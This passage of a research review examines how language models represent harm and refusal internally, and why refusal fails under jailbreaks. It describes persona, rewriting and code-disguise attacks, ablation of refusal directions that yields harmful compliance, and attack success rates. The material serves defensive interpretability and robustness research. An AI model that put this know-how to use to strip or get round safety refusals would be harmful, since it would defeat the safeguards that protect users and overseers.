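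The result for the harmfulness direction is convincing because a push that usually leads to a refusal led here to an affirmative word, as it should if it changed the model's judgement of the request. The result for the refusal direction is harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues conclude that this direction leaves the judgement unchanged, but it favours negative words, so it would push the answer towards "No" whatever the model's judgement was. Neutral labels, such as A and B, would make a better test.

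*Knowing without Acting* (2026) reports that strongly amplifying a harm-recognition direction changed how a model interpreted ambiguous prompts but did not increase refusals. This is in tension with the steering experiment, though the two studies may have isolated somewhat different directions. If the newer result holds generally, recognizing harm is not enough to make a model refuse, even when nobody is attacking it.

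### What the two signals do when refusal fails

Zhao and colleagues next measured both signals on prompts that had got models to comply, including ones that used persuasion, fixed templates or strings found by automated search. The refusal signal was generally low, as it is for accepted requests, but the harmfulness signal was still high for some prompts. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) reports a similar pattern for roleplay prompts. The contrast between harmful and harmless requests stays strong at the request but weakens where the answer begins.

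Zhao and colleagues built a classifier, Latent Guard, from the harmfulness signal. It correctly classified 75 per cent of the persuasion prompts that had worked against Qwen2, compared with 17.8 per cent for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe requests. This suggests that harm was still readable in most of these prompts, though Latent Guard classified about a quarter as harmless.

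The harmfulness signal also barely changed when the researchers fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so this result is not evidence about context, but it shows that a model can learn to comply with harmful requests while still distinguishing them internally from harmless ones.

How far the two signals can separate the three explanations depends on the combination.

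| Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal | Explanation it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | Outweighed |
| Strong | Weak | Suppressed or not triggered |
| Weak | Weak | Not triggered, or suppressed at the stage of recognising harm |
| Weak | Strong | Outweighed, with something other than recognised harm driving refusal |

A weak refusal signal could mean that refusal was suppressed or that it was never triggered, because a projection, like Swain and Dutta's encoder alignment, measures only what is left after any inhibition. A strong harmfulness signal doesn't settle which happened, since refusal may need a second cue, such as a sign that the Assistant is speaking. These studies didn't measure an equivalent pair of signals for courtesy. One might look for a direction that tracks whether the model is answering a person, and another that tracks courteous wording.

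### Three attacks with three different patterns

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found more than one of these combinations in the same models. They computed the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, then measured three kinds of successful attack. They computed a second pair from the first 32 tokens of the models' replies, using the difference between harmful and benign replies for harmfulness and the difference between refusals and harmful replies for refusal.

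| What the attack does | Harmfulness before the reply | Refusal before the reply | Both signals during the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the model a persona | Present | Lowered | Strong |
| Rewrites the request in other terms | Lowered | Raised | Strong |
| Disguises the request as code | Lowered | Lowered | Weak, but distinct from harmless replies |

Chua and colleagues say that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction before the reply begins. But in their own measurements, the rewriting attack succeeded even though the refusal signal had risen, which fits the view that refusal is outweighed. The persona attack fits either suppression or a failure to trigger refusal. The code attack looks most like a failure to trigger it, since its prompts lie close to harmless ones on both measures.

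During the reply, the signals for the first two attacks became strong again while the model was writing harmful text. Chua and colleagues argue that this comes too late, because the prompt has already committed the model to complying. If so, refusal may be suppressed or not triggered at the first word, then active but outweighed a sentence later, because the text so far makes further compliance more likely. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) found that small models registered harm as strongly in requests they complied with as in those they refused. Its comparison with base models suggested that a compliant opening leads to further compliance mostly through ordinary text continuation.

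The recovery during the reply may look stronger than it is. Chua and colleagues took each reading at the token where that type of prompt produced its peak, which favours high values. The harmfulness direction for replies also separates harmful text from benign text, so a high reading could reflect only the topic of what the model has just written.

### Training both signals to rise

Chua and colleagues used these measurements to design a form of fine-tuning that makes both signals rise on harmful requests. Let *p*ₕ be the cosine similarity between the activation at the end of the request and the harmfulness direction, and *p*ᵣ the similarity between the activation at the last template token and the refusal direction. For a harmful request, training reduces

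*L* = max(0, *m* − *p*ₕ) + max(0, *m* − *p*ᵣ),

where *m* is a target. If *m* were 0.5 and a prompt gave *p*ₕ = 0.6 and *p*ᵣ = 0.1, the first term would be 0 and the second 0.4, so training would raise only the refusal signal. For harmless requests, a similar formula pushes positive values down to zero. The researchers applied the same method to the replies. They also trained the model to write refusals and penalised changes to its predictions on harmless prompts.

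The table compares the result with the original models and with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. All figures are percentages. The second column averages four attacks, and the last averages five tests of general ability.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Code attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests refused on one test | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 43.0 | 35.0 | 10.9 | 66.8 |
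| Llama, ordinary fine-tuning | 15.7 | 45.5 | 23.9 | 64.7 |
| Llama, both signals trained | 9.2 | 29.0 | 3.5 | 67.0 |
| Qwen, original | 63.2 | 41.7 | 9.1 | 71.4 |
| Qwen, ordinary fine-tuning | 25.7 | 50.5 | 33.9 | 63.0 |
| Qwen, both signals trained | 13.3 | 34.0 | 2.6 | 71.7 |

The method cut the average success rate of attacks by more than a factor of four without making the models less useful. It helped least against the code attack, where neither signal was present. Chua and colleagues explain that the training can only amplify an existing signal. Similarly, strengthening a courtesy component would not help if the quarrel over the apple tree never activates it. The limit was less severe in Llama 3.1 70B, where the success rate of code attacks fell from 68.8 to 24.2 per cent.

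The method's formula has two separate terms, each of which raises one signal regardless of the other, although the method is described as coupling the two directions. Its success therefore doesn't prove that a broken link between harm and refusal caused the original failures. Ordinary fine-tuning also lacked the penalty for changing predictions on harmless prompts, which may explain part of the difference in needless refusals.

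### Whether attacks make a request look harmless

*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026), an earlier study first circulated in 2024, drew the simpler conclusion that successful attacks lower the model's perception of harm. The researchers collected 26 types of attack and 352 harmful requests, and tested four models that were easy to attack and three Llama models that were more resistant. They derived a harmfulness direction from pairs of similarly worded questions, one harmful and one harmless. In most of the models, successful attacks made the activation at the end of the request less similar to this direction.

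The attacks that lowered the harmfulness signal most were not the ones that succeeded most often. One attack on Qwen1.5 14B lowered the signal relatively little but succeeded about 96 per cent of the time.

Ball and colleagues also measured how much of the attacks' effect depended on harmfulness. For each type of attack, they computed the average change it made to the activations, then subtracted that change while the model processed other types of attack that had succeeded. They repeated this after removing the harmfulness component from the change. The table gives the percentage of attacks that still worked.

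| Model | Whole change subtracted | Change subtracted without its harmfulness component | Random direction subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2 | 48 | 66 |
| Vicuna 7B | 2 | 40 | 57 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1 | 30 | 61 |
| MPT 7B | 5 | 7 | 71 |

The harmfulness component accounted for most of the protection beyond that of a random direction in the two Vicuna models, but almost none of it in MPT 7B. Ball and colleagues conclude that lowering perceived harm is a central mechanism in most of the models but not the only one. They suggest that in other cases the model may recognise the harm without triggering a refusal, or its training to follow instructions may override refusal.

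Later work further limits this finding. Ball and colleagues checked their direction by showing that it could make models refuse harmless questions, but Zhao and colleagues found that both the harmfulness and refusal directions pass this test. The component that Ball and colleagues removed may therefore have included some of the push to refuse. A weaker signal can also remain on the harmful side of the boundary between harmful and harmless.

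Cosine similarity can also fall when the harmfulness component has not changed. An activation with 3 units along the harmfulness direction and 4 at right angles to it has a similarity of 0.6. If an attack adds unrelated content that increases the 4 to 9.5, the similarity drops to 0.3, although the harmfulness component is still 3. With these qualifications, lower perceived harm remains a plausible explanation for some attacks, including two of the three in *HARC*. It does not explain the third, a persona attack, which left the harmfulness signal in place.

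Context might also change how the model interprets a request. In *Who's asking?*, Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama 2 13B's representation of the user affects its answers to 100 requests, most of them harmful but phrased indirectly. The model answered 39 per cent of them by default. Adding statements in which the user described their character mostly lowered that figure, and curiosity was the only favourable trait that raised it significantly. Steering the model's representation of the user had larger effects. The model answered 52 per cent of the requests when it was steered away from seeing the user as selfish.

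To find out why, the researchers copied activations from the steered requests into a new prompt that asked the model to explain the user's motives. The explanations became more charitable. The model described a question about making a loud noise with household items as a fun project to help someone relax, and a question about selling products similar to popular brands as an attempt to avoid plagiarism. If the model interprets a request as innocent, it sees less harm that would trigger a refusal. Because this evidence comes from steering, it shows that changing how the model interprets a request can weaken refusal, but not that ordinary prompts often have this effect. Written descriptions of the user more often made the model cautious.

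### How the signals change over a reply

A measurement taken before the first word of a reply can miss a model that refuses and then complies. In *JailbreakLens*, He, Xu and colleagues (2024) followed whole replies from five Llama and Vicuna models under seven kinds of attack. In each model, they identified the attention head that contributed most to refusal words on harmful requests and the one that contributed most to affirmative words on harmless requests. The table shows the activity of these heads in Llama 2 7B before the reply begins, scaled so that 1 is each head's usual activity on the requests it responds to.

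| Prompt | Affirmation head | Refusal head |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless request | 1.00 | −0.08 |
| Plain harmful request | −0.02 | 1.00 |
| Attack: string found by automated search | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Attack: repeated rewriting by other models | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Attack: request nested in another task | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Attack: disguise as code | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| Attack: layered fiction | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Attack: evolved prompts, first method | 0.02 | 0.76 |
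| Attack: evolved prompts, second method | 0.07 | 0.28 |

Two of the seven attacks left the refusal head fully active in this model, although He and colleagues say that all seven suppress it and strengthen the affirmation head. Across all five models, the refusal head kept at least 85 per cent of its usual activity in 13 of the 35 combinations of model and attack. For one prompt that used an automatically found string, the model's five most likely choices included both refusal words and affirmative words, with the affirmative words much more likely. This is close to a direct observation of refusal being outweighed.

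The other attack that left the head fully active is less clear. In He and colleagues' example, refusal words still ranked highest at the start, so the attack had not yet overcome refusal. A single head can also stay active while the total refusal signal falls. Chua and colleagues cite earlier work in which strings found by automated search suppressed the refusal direction as a whole.

He and colleagues also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a property from activations, to separate harmful prompts from safe ones. Attacks that the probes scored as more harmless tended to have larger shifts in the two heads, with correlations between 0.64 and 0.79. But they measured the shift as the affirmation head's activity minus the refusal head's, so a large shift could mean that refusal activity had fallen or that affirmation activity had risen. The correlation therefore does not favour suppression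 over outweighing.

Under one attack that used layered fiction, the refusal signal never rose much. Under another that used evolved prompts, the model began with an apology while the refusal head was active, but the signal faded and the model went on to help. Something had clearly triggered refusal at the start of that reply. The later fading is less informative, because the signal is strongest in the opening words even in an ordinary refusal.

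Choosing which token position to read is even harder in models that write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) found that fixing the text of the reasoning made the final decision to refuse or comply much more consistent, so the decision depends partly on text the model has not yet written when the prompt ends. An affirmative first word is also poor evidence that the model will not refuse. According to *First Token Matters* (2026), such words become the model's top predictions whether or not the final answer is harmful, because they serve to start the reasoning.

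Some reasoning models show a pattern that looks more like suppression than anything found in studies of ordinary chat models. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to predict refusal and applied it throughout the reasoning. In several poorly aligned models, the probe's refusal score stayed high while the model reasoned about a harmful request, then dropped sharply at the fixed tokens that close the reasoning. Well-aligned models showed little or no drop. Yin and colleagues attribute the drop to a small group of attention heads that work against refusal.

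Here the signal appears before it disappears, so it is less likely that refusal was never triggered. But the probe was trained to separate refusals of harmful requests from answers to ordinary chat, so its high scores during the reasoning may reflect recognition of harm instead of a push to refuse. If so, the drop marks the point where recognizing harm fails to produce a push to refuse.

### What a probe may be reading

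These conclusions all depend on whether the measured signal is labelled correctly. Wang, Wei and colleagues (*False Sense of Security*, 2025) trained probes on Gemma, Llama and Qwen models to detect harmful requests. The probes were right more than 98 per cent of the time on new examples from the collections used in training, but they often failed on unfamiliar collections. The accuracy of one probe for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 99.5 per cent to 29 and 42 per cent on two new sets of harmful requests.

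The researchers then replaced the harmful content of the requests with something innocent and kept the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still classified between 63 and 92 per cent of these requests as harmful. When they reworded the same innocent requests, the probes correctly classified between 83 and 100 per cent of them as harmless. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases, without using a language model, usually scored above 95 per cent on familiar data. The probes had evidently learned more about how people phrase harmful requests than about harm.

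This shows that a probe can do well on the usual data without finding a representation of harm, not that the models lack one. A difference between averages has the same weakness. Ball and colleagues, and He and colleagues, reduced the problem by pairing harmful requests with similarly worded harmless ones. Chua and colleagues took their harmful and harmless prompts from separate collections, which are likely to differ in form. Their low readings for the code attack might therefore mean only that code looks unlike the requests used to compute the directions. They suggest including such prompts in future.

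A "refusal direction" can have the same fault. Ghandeharioun and colleagues computed one direction from statements about refusing and another from statements about complying. In the early layers the two directions were very similar, probably because the statements shared most of their words. Their persona directions were also more similar to one another when the expected answer was "Yes", regardless of the persona.

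An accurate probe can show that information is present in a model's activations, but not that the model uses it. Zhao and colleagues' steering experiments show that a model can act on the harmfulness direction when it processes a harmless request, but under an attack the same signal might be strong and still not affect the reply. To find out, researchers would have to change the signal in the context where the model fails to refuse.

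## Removing and restoring internal components

Removing a component, known as ablation, can show whether it affects a model's reply, but only in the context where researchers remove it. If a model stops refusing a request once a component is removed, its refusal of that request depended on the component. This doesn't show what the component does under a prompt that already gets the model to comply.

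### Where the removal takes place

Few tests remove refusal components where refusal has already failed. Most ablations of refusal begin with requests that the model refuses. Swain and Dutta removed features on refused requests. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, used harmful prompts that their models nearly always refused. Yamaguchi and colleagues made their main comparison on prompts that every model they studied refused. Chowdhury and colleagues removed the refusal signal only from plain requests and tried to restore it only under roleplay.

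One reason may be that such a test needs a finer measure than a count of refusals. If a model already complies, ablation can barely lower the count, so the researcher has to measure the change in log-odds instead. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) takes this kind of approach, scoring how strongly the first token of the reply leans towards refusal with and without the ablation, then taking the difference. In one of its models, all 300 refusals began with the same word, and none of 180 compliant answers did. The paper also warns that a change in the score does not guarantee a change in behaviour.

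As in the apple-tree example, a fall in the log-odds would suggest that refusal had been outweighed, while no change would suggest that it had been suppressed or never triggered.

The result also depends on what the researcher puts in the component's place. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all the usual kinds of ablation on one scale. Suppose a component has activation *a* on one prompt and *a*′ on a matched prompt of the opposite kind, and let *m* be the midpoint between them. Setting the component to a value *v* on the first prompt gives it a dose of

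λ = 2(*v* − *m*) / (*a* − *a*′).

A dose of +1 leaves the component unchanged, 0 sets it midway between its values on the two prompts, and −1 sets it to its value on the matched prompt. If a refusal signal is 6 on a harmful request and 2 on the matched harmless request, setting it to zero is a dose of −2, which takes it well below its value on the harmless request.

The choice of replacement value matters when a context has already made refusal fail. Suppose an attack has reduced a component's signal on a harmful request to 2, no higher than its value on a harmless request for a cake recipe. Setting the signal to zero would probably still lower the log-odds of refusal, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the component was still promoting refusal. Replacing the signal with its value on the harmless request would avoid this mistake.

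### How concentrated refusal is

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* found that each of 13 open chat models had one direction whose removal largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests. Adding that direction made the models refuse harmless requests, including one about the health benefits of yoga.

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found several other refusal directions that were independent of the original one, in the sense that removing either barely changed the model's activity along the other. Removing any of them produced far more compliance than removing a random vector did, though the effect weakened as they added more directions. They suggest that the search may have become harder, or that a model has only a limited number of such directions.

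Refusal can have several mechanisms that do not influence one another and still fail when any one of them is missing. Suppose three directions each add 3 to the log-odds of refusal and everything else subtracts 7. The total is +2, and the model refuses 88 per cent of the time. Removing any one direction lowers the total to −1 and the refusal rate to 27 per cent.

Refusal is also spread across layers. In one Llama model, ablation had the same effect when it left out the layer that had supplied the most effective direction. Chowdhury and colleagues likewise found that the most effective place to intervene varied between models and between roleplay framings.

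Training data may affect how many directions a model's refusal depends on. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports that training on refusals with varied openings can spread refusal over more directions and weaken the effect of removing one. A single direction could therefore dominate in many chat models partly because they learned to refuse with stock phrases.

Ablation works less reliably in models that reason before answering than in ordinary chat models. Yamaguchi and colleagues removed a refusal direction from four open reasoning models. Harmful compliance rose in all four, but scores on harmless reasoning tests typically fell by 5 to 30 per cent, so some of the change in refusal could come from general damage to the models.

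The decision to refuse also forms differently in different reasoning models. Yamaguchi and colleagues looked at prompts for which the written reasoning largely determined the outcome. In a Llama model trained to imitate a larger model's reasoning, the first sentence often determined whether the model refused, and two sentences with nearly the same meaning could lead to opposite results. In GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI explicitly trained to reason about safety rules, the decision formed more gradually. A decision that develops over many sentences is probably harder to change by ablating one direction, though the study does not establish that this is why ablation was less reliable.

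### Why a working component can look unnecessary

Removing a component can change what the others do. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that removing one attention layer caused another to compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found the same tendency across several model families and sizes. The compensation was usually incomplete, varied a lot between prompts, and sometimes overshot the original effect.

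Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, followed the process in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, using a harmless sentence. Mary and John go to the store, John gives a drink to someone, and the model has to supply the recipient's name. Three attention heads produce much of the signal for "Mary". In the intact model, the logit for the right name is 2.57 higher than the logit for the wrong one.

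When the researchers removed the three heads, this margin fell only to 2.29. The combined direct contribution of eight backup heads had risen from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers repeated the removal but held the backups at their original outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57. Removing the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

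Removing only the three main heads would make them seem unimportant, and removing only the backups could do the same for the backups. Gong and colleagues prove that measuring one component at a time in the intact model cannot always distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. They therefore measure each candidate's effect with and without the main heads, and rank candidates by how much the effect grows when the main heads are removed. Their ranking placed a known backup above another head about 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that used only the intact model.

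Prakash and colleagues found something similar for refusal. They searched the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B for sets of features whose removal turned a refusal into compliance. Many of the features they found were inactive on the refused prompts (77 of 110 in Llama and 1,656 of 2,538 in Gemma).

When the researchers left the inactive features out of the ablation, the number of prompts on which it worked fell from about 600 to 372 in Llama and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma. Setting an inactive feature to zero should change nothing, so these features probably become active once the others are gone and then support refusal in their place. Removing an equal number of randomly chosen active features produced compliance on no prompts in Llama and five in Gemma.

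About 72 per cent of the dormant features in Llama became active at the marker that opens every text, which complicates the result. Activity at this marker cannot depend on the request, which comes later, so these features must have been responding to the ablation and cannot be a second detector of harm. They may still affect refusal, because later tokens attend to the marker. When the researchers raised the corresponding features in Gemma, the model described meditation as harmful or refused to discuss it. But a feature that favours refusal whenever the network is damaged is a weaker backup than one that detects dangerous requests.

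Compensation by backup components would also distort a test in a context where the model fails to refuse. Suppose a refusal component still adds 4 to the log-odds of refusal there, but removing it causes backups to add 3. The log-odds then fall by only 1, so the component seems to have almost stopped working when it was actually outweighed. To avoid this, researchers can hold the other components at their original values during the removal, or remove the backups too.

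### Backups, counterweights and suppressed components

A dormant backup is easy to mistake for a suppressed component, since both are inactive and both can become active when a researcher removes another component. But removing a suppressor should make refusal more likely, whereas removing the main refusal component should leave refusal about as likely as before, or less likely, even though a backup has become active.

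Comparing the failing context with an ordinary refusal also helps identify suppression. A backup component is inactive even when the model refuses normally, so its inactivity under an attack doesn't indicate suppression. A suppressed component should be active in the ordinary refusal and become less active under the attack. Swain and Dutta met this requirement in their comparison of prompts by choosing features that were active on refused requests.

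If a backup takes over when a researcher removes the main component, why doesn't it take over when an attack prompt silences that component? The prompt may have removed an input that both need, or it may have suppressed both. Or the backup may be active but too weak to overcome the compliance that the prompt has strengthened. Recording the known backups during successful attacks could help researchers distinguish these explanations.

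Ahmad and colleagues doubt that backups switch on at all. They asked four instruction-tuned models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried slightly more than half of the verdict. They then changed the signal in those neurons by different doses and measured how much other parts of the network contributed. Within the normal range, a part's contribution *E* followed a straight line:

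*E*(λ) = *own* + γλ.

Here *own* is the part's contribution at the midpoint dose, and γ is how strongly the part responds to the main neurons. When γ is negative, the part is a counterweight, and its support for the verdict grows as the main signal weakens. With invented values of *own* = 1 and γ = −3, it contributes −2 in the intact model, +1 when the main signal is at its midpoint and +4 when the signal is reversed. The part responds in the same proportion throughout, but a researcher who compared only the intact and fully altered models would see it change from opposing the verdict to supporting it, and might mistake this for a backup switching on.

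Of the 81 parts the main neurons could influence, 68 responded reliably in this way, and 52 of those were counterweights. The lines also predicted contributions at doses the researchers had not used to fit them. Gong and colleagues' result is compatible with this account because the backup heads in GPT-2 were already contributing before the ablation and contributed more with each main head removed. The account fits Prakash and colleagues' features less well because they were completely inactive beforehand. Ahmad and colleagues studied only a one-word verdict, so it is unclear how far their account applies to refusal.

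Opposition between components is normal even without ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer has written. On ordinary text, the average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' outputs was about −0.2. The correction grew roughly in proportion to the previous layer's output and developed during pre-training.

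A component that works against refusal may do so just as strongly when the model refuses. It is evidence that the prompt suppressed refusal only if it works against refusal more strongly in the context where the model fails to refuse than in the one where it refuses.

### Bringing refusal back

In a restoration test, researchers take a context in which the model fails to refuse and return a component to the activity it has when the model refuses. If refusal comes back, the loss of that activity may have caused the failure. Results so far are mixed. Swain and Dutta restored refusal in only 15 per cent of cases, while Chowdhury and colleagues restored it almost completely under some roleplay framings and hardly at all under others.

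A successful restoration is weak evidence without controls, because any large disturbance can change a reply. Researchers therefore compare the intervention with a random direction of equal size. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) applied the same control to removal, in a language model that has no attention mechanism. Removing the model's own refusal direction produced harmful answers to 41.5 per cent of harmful prompts, compared with 44 or 45 per cent for a direction carried over from Llama or Mistral and 9 per cent for a random direction. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) found that removing attention heads linked to refusal reduced refusal more than removing random heads. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* adds a stricter control, a direction computed in the usual way but from two sets of harmless requests. This direction resembles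 the real one in its general structure but is unrelated to harm.

Another control is to check that the model still answers harmless requests, worded similarly to the harmful ones, when the intervention is strong enough to restore refusal of the harmful ones. An intervention that makes a model refuse to discuss yoga will probably make it refuse an attack too, regardless of what the attack had done to the model.

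Researchers also need to check that the text remains fluent. A badly disrupted model may produce nonsense, which an automatic judge can count as safe because it contains nothing harmful. Prakash and colleagues found this fault in one widely used judge and replaced it. All the answers produced with the carried-over directions were coherent in the experiment on the model without attention.

Even a selective, fluent refusal does not prove that the original mechanism is working again, because the intervention may have produced the refusing words directly while the steps that normally lead to them stayed inactive. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that pushing a model in the direction of refusal often had little effect on factual questions it normally answered correctly, and that about half the answers still gave the fact after a forced refusal opening.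 The direction evidently controlled the opening words, while the rest of the answer depended on what the model knew. These refusals were claims of ignorance, but a harmful request could produce the same pattern, with an apology followed by help.

Stronger evidence would come from intervening at an early stage and at normal strength, then checking that the later refusal components regain their usual activity. Another approach is to remove whatever opposes refusal, without adding anything. Yin and colleagues did this in the reasoning models whose refusal signal dropped just before the answer. They scored each attention head by how much its output raised or lowered the signal at that point, then scaled down the heads that lowered it most. Doing this to about 3 per cent of the heads brought the success rate of harmful requests below 10 per cent in poorly aligned models.

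This is one of the few removal tests in a context where refusal fails, and it is better evidence than a forced refusal because the researchers did not add a refusal signal. But they removed heads that oppose refusal, so the test does not measure what the refusal components were still contributing. If those heads oppose refusal in every context, removing them would make the model more inclined to refuse whether or not the prompt had strengthened them. To rule this out, researchers would need to show that the heads oppose refusal more strongly when it fails, and that removing them does not make the model refuse harmless requests.

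### Training a model to refuse without its usual direction

Temporary ablation tests the routes to refusal that a model already has. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked in *Beyond Surface Alignment* whether training could build others. They fine-tuned four chat models to refuse harmful requests while randomly removing the refusal direction from their activations. The direction was removed only where both the layer and the token position had been randomly selected. In the main version, each had a 50% chance of selection, so the direction was removed from about a quarter of the possible places. Some training examples also included the start of a harmful reply, after which the model had to switch to a refusal.

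The researchers then tested the trained models by removing the refusal direction everywhere. They did this once with the direction from the original model and once with a direction computed from the trained model. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded under each removal. The middle columns show models trained on the same data without random ablation.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary training, old direction removed | Ordinary training, new direction removed | Random ablation, old direction removed | Random ablation, new direction removed |
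|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 92.5 | 76.6 | 77.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 90.4 | 16.3 | 80.6 | 0.0 | 36.9 |
| Gemma 7B | 78.9 | 76.6 | 77.4 | 1.3 | 0.0 |

After training with random ablation, all three models refused almost every request even with their old refusal direction removed. In Llama 2, however, removing the new direction produced harmful answers to more than a third of requests, so refusal had partly moved to a different direction. The same happened in Llama 3 when each random draw triggered ablation only 30 per cent of the time. Removing the old direction produced harmful answers to 11 per cent of requests, compared with 74 per cent for the new one. When the probability of ablation was 50 per cent, both figures were below 4 per cent. With enough ablation during training, refusal apparently stopped depending on any one direction that the usual method can find.

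A transformer can therefore refuse without the direction that its refusals originally depended on. Because the training changed the weights, this result doesn't show that the other routes were there from the start, dormant or suppressed. In models trained on the same data without random ablation, removing a newly computed direction still stopped most refusals. This suggests that any alternatives already present were too weak to keep refusal going.

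Xie and colleagues designed the method on the assumption that attacks work by weakening the refusal direction. The results against prompt-based attacks give this some support. In Llama 3, attacks that disguised a request as code succeeded 46.7 per cent of the time after training without random ablation and 0.2 per cent after training with it, although the training data included no such attacks. The model trained with random ablation also refused more harmless requests from a deliberately difficult set, 28.5 per cent compared with 20 per cent. But a general readiness to refuse cannot fully explain its resistance to the code attacks. A version trained with neither random ablation nor the harmful openings refused 39.5 per cent of those harmless requests, yet the code attacks still succeeded 58.8 per cent of the time.

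Mistral 7B gave a different result. For this model, the researchers computed the refusal direction after ordinary refusal training instead of taking it from the original model. After they trained Mistral with random ablation, removing that direction produced no harmful answers, but code attacks still succeeded 73.5 per cent of the time. This may be because Mistral does not recognise the harm in a request written as code, in which case additional routes to refusal would not be triggered either.

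## Comparing prompts that differ in one part of the context

A prompt that gets a model to comply usually differs from an ordinary request in several ways. It may be longer, give the model a role, describe an invented situation and dictate the form of the answer. Contrast prompts change one of these features and keep the rest, so researchers can see which one matters. The method does not require access to a model's internals, but it is more informative when combined with interventions on activations.

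### Matching a harmful request with a harmless one

When a model refuses a harmful request but answers a question about cooking, the difference could come from the topic or vocabulary rather than the harm. A closer match keeps the topic, grammar and kind of answer the same and changes only the aim. For example, a researcher might pair a question about getting into someone else's account with one about getting back into one's own, then place both in the same context. A context that changes only the reply to the harmful question has affected something specific to harm, whereas one that disrupts both replies has a more general effect.

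*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) uses a similar method to compare two reasons for refusing, lack of knowledge and safety. Both prompts in a pair fill the same template, such as a question about how to find a phone number, so they ask for the same concrete thing. The requests must match as well as the wording, because two similar sentences can ask for different actions. The last step is to check how models respond to the finished prompts.

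Prompts meant to differ in only one way can also differ in a second. In *Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models* (2026), the original harmless instructions all suited the persona that the model was playing, and the harmful ones all clashed with it, so any difference in behaviour could have come from the harm or from the clash. To separate the two, the paper added harmful instructions that suited the persona and harmless ones that did not.

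Paired prompts also need to match in length. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) compares requests to organise other people with requests to act alone, using 108 pairs with no average difference in word count. It also includes 12 non-political prompts as placebos.

The log-odds of a refusing opening are a practical measure for comparing prompts. Sampled text depends partly on how software picks each token, and more random sampling can lose a refusal that the model would give if it always took its most probable token. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) addresses this by first checking the most probable opening, since a few tokens usually show whether the model is refusing. Log-odds are especially useful when parts of a context act together.

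### Why adding one part at a time can mislead

The prompt about the apple tree quarrel has two parts, the pasted insults and an instruction to continue in the same manner. Suppose the log-odds of a courteous reply are +3 when both parts are absent. The table gives three invented examples of how the parts might combine, with the probability of a courteous reply in brackets.

| How the parts combine | Neither | Insults only | Instruction only | Both |
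|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their effects add up | +3 (95%) | +1 (73%) | +1 (73%) | −1 (27%) |
| They reinforce each other | +3 (95%) | +2.5 (92%) | +2.5 (92%) | −3 (5%) |
| Either one is enough | +3 (95%) | −2 (12%) | −2 (12%) | −2 (12%) |

If the parts reinforce each other, a researcher who adds them separately sees courtesy fall by only three percentage points each time and may conclude that neither matters. If either one is enough, removing one part from the full prompt changes nothing, so each looks irrelevant in turn. Testing all four combinations avoids both mistakes. The interaction between the parts is

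*I* = *L*(both) − *L*(insults) − *L*(instruction) + *L*(neither),

where *L* is the log-odds of courtesy. It is 0 in the first row, −5 in the second and +5 in the third.

Percentages can make two parts of the context appear to interact even when they don't. In the first row, each part alone lowers the chance of courtesy by 22 points, but together they lower it by 68. The extra 24 points come entirely from converting log-odds to probabilities.

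In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro either eight documents of reckless advice about finance or extreme sports, or safe documents within two words of the same length. They then asked it questions on unrelated subjects, with or without an instruction to continue the documents' pattern. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

| Documents | Instruction to continue | Finance | Sports |
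|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless | No | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| Safe | Yes | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Reckless | Yes | 54.3 | 54.3 |

Simple addition could produce these rates, even though they look like a clear interaction. Suppose the probability of a misaligned answer starts at 0.01 per cent, or −9.2 in log-odds, and each part adds 4.7. One part alone raises it to about 1 per cent, or less than one misaligned answer on average in the 70 that the researchers collected per condition. Both parts together raise it to 55 per cent. Distinguishing addition from reinforcement here would require the model's probabilities. Liu and colleagues also point out that ordinary instruction following predicts their result, since a model that continues safe advice should give safe answers.

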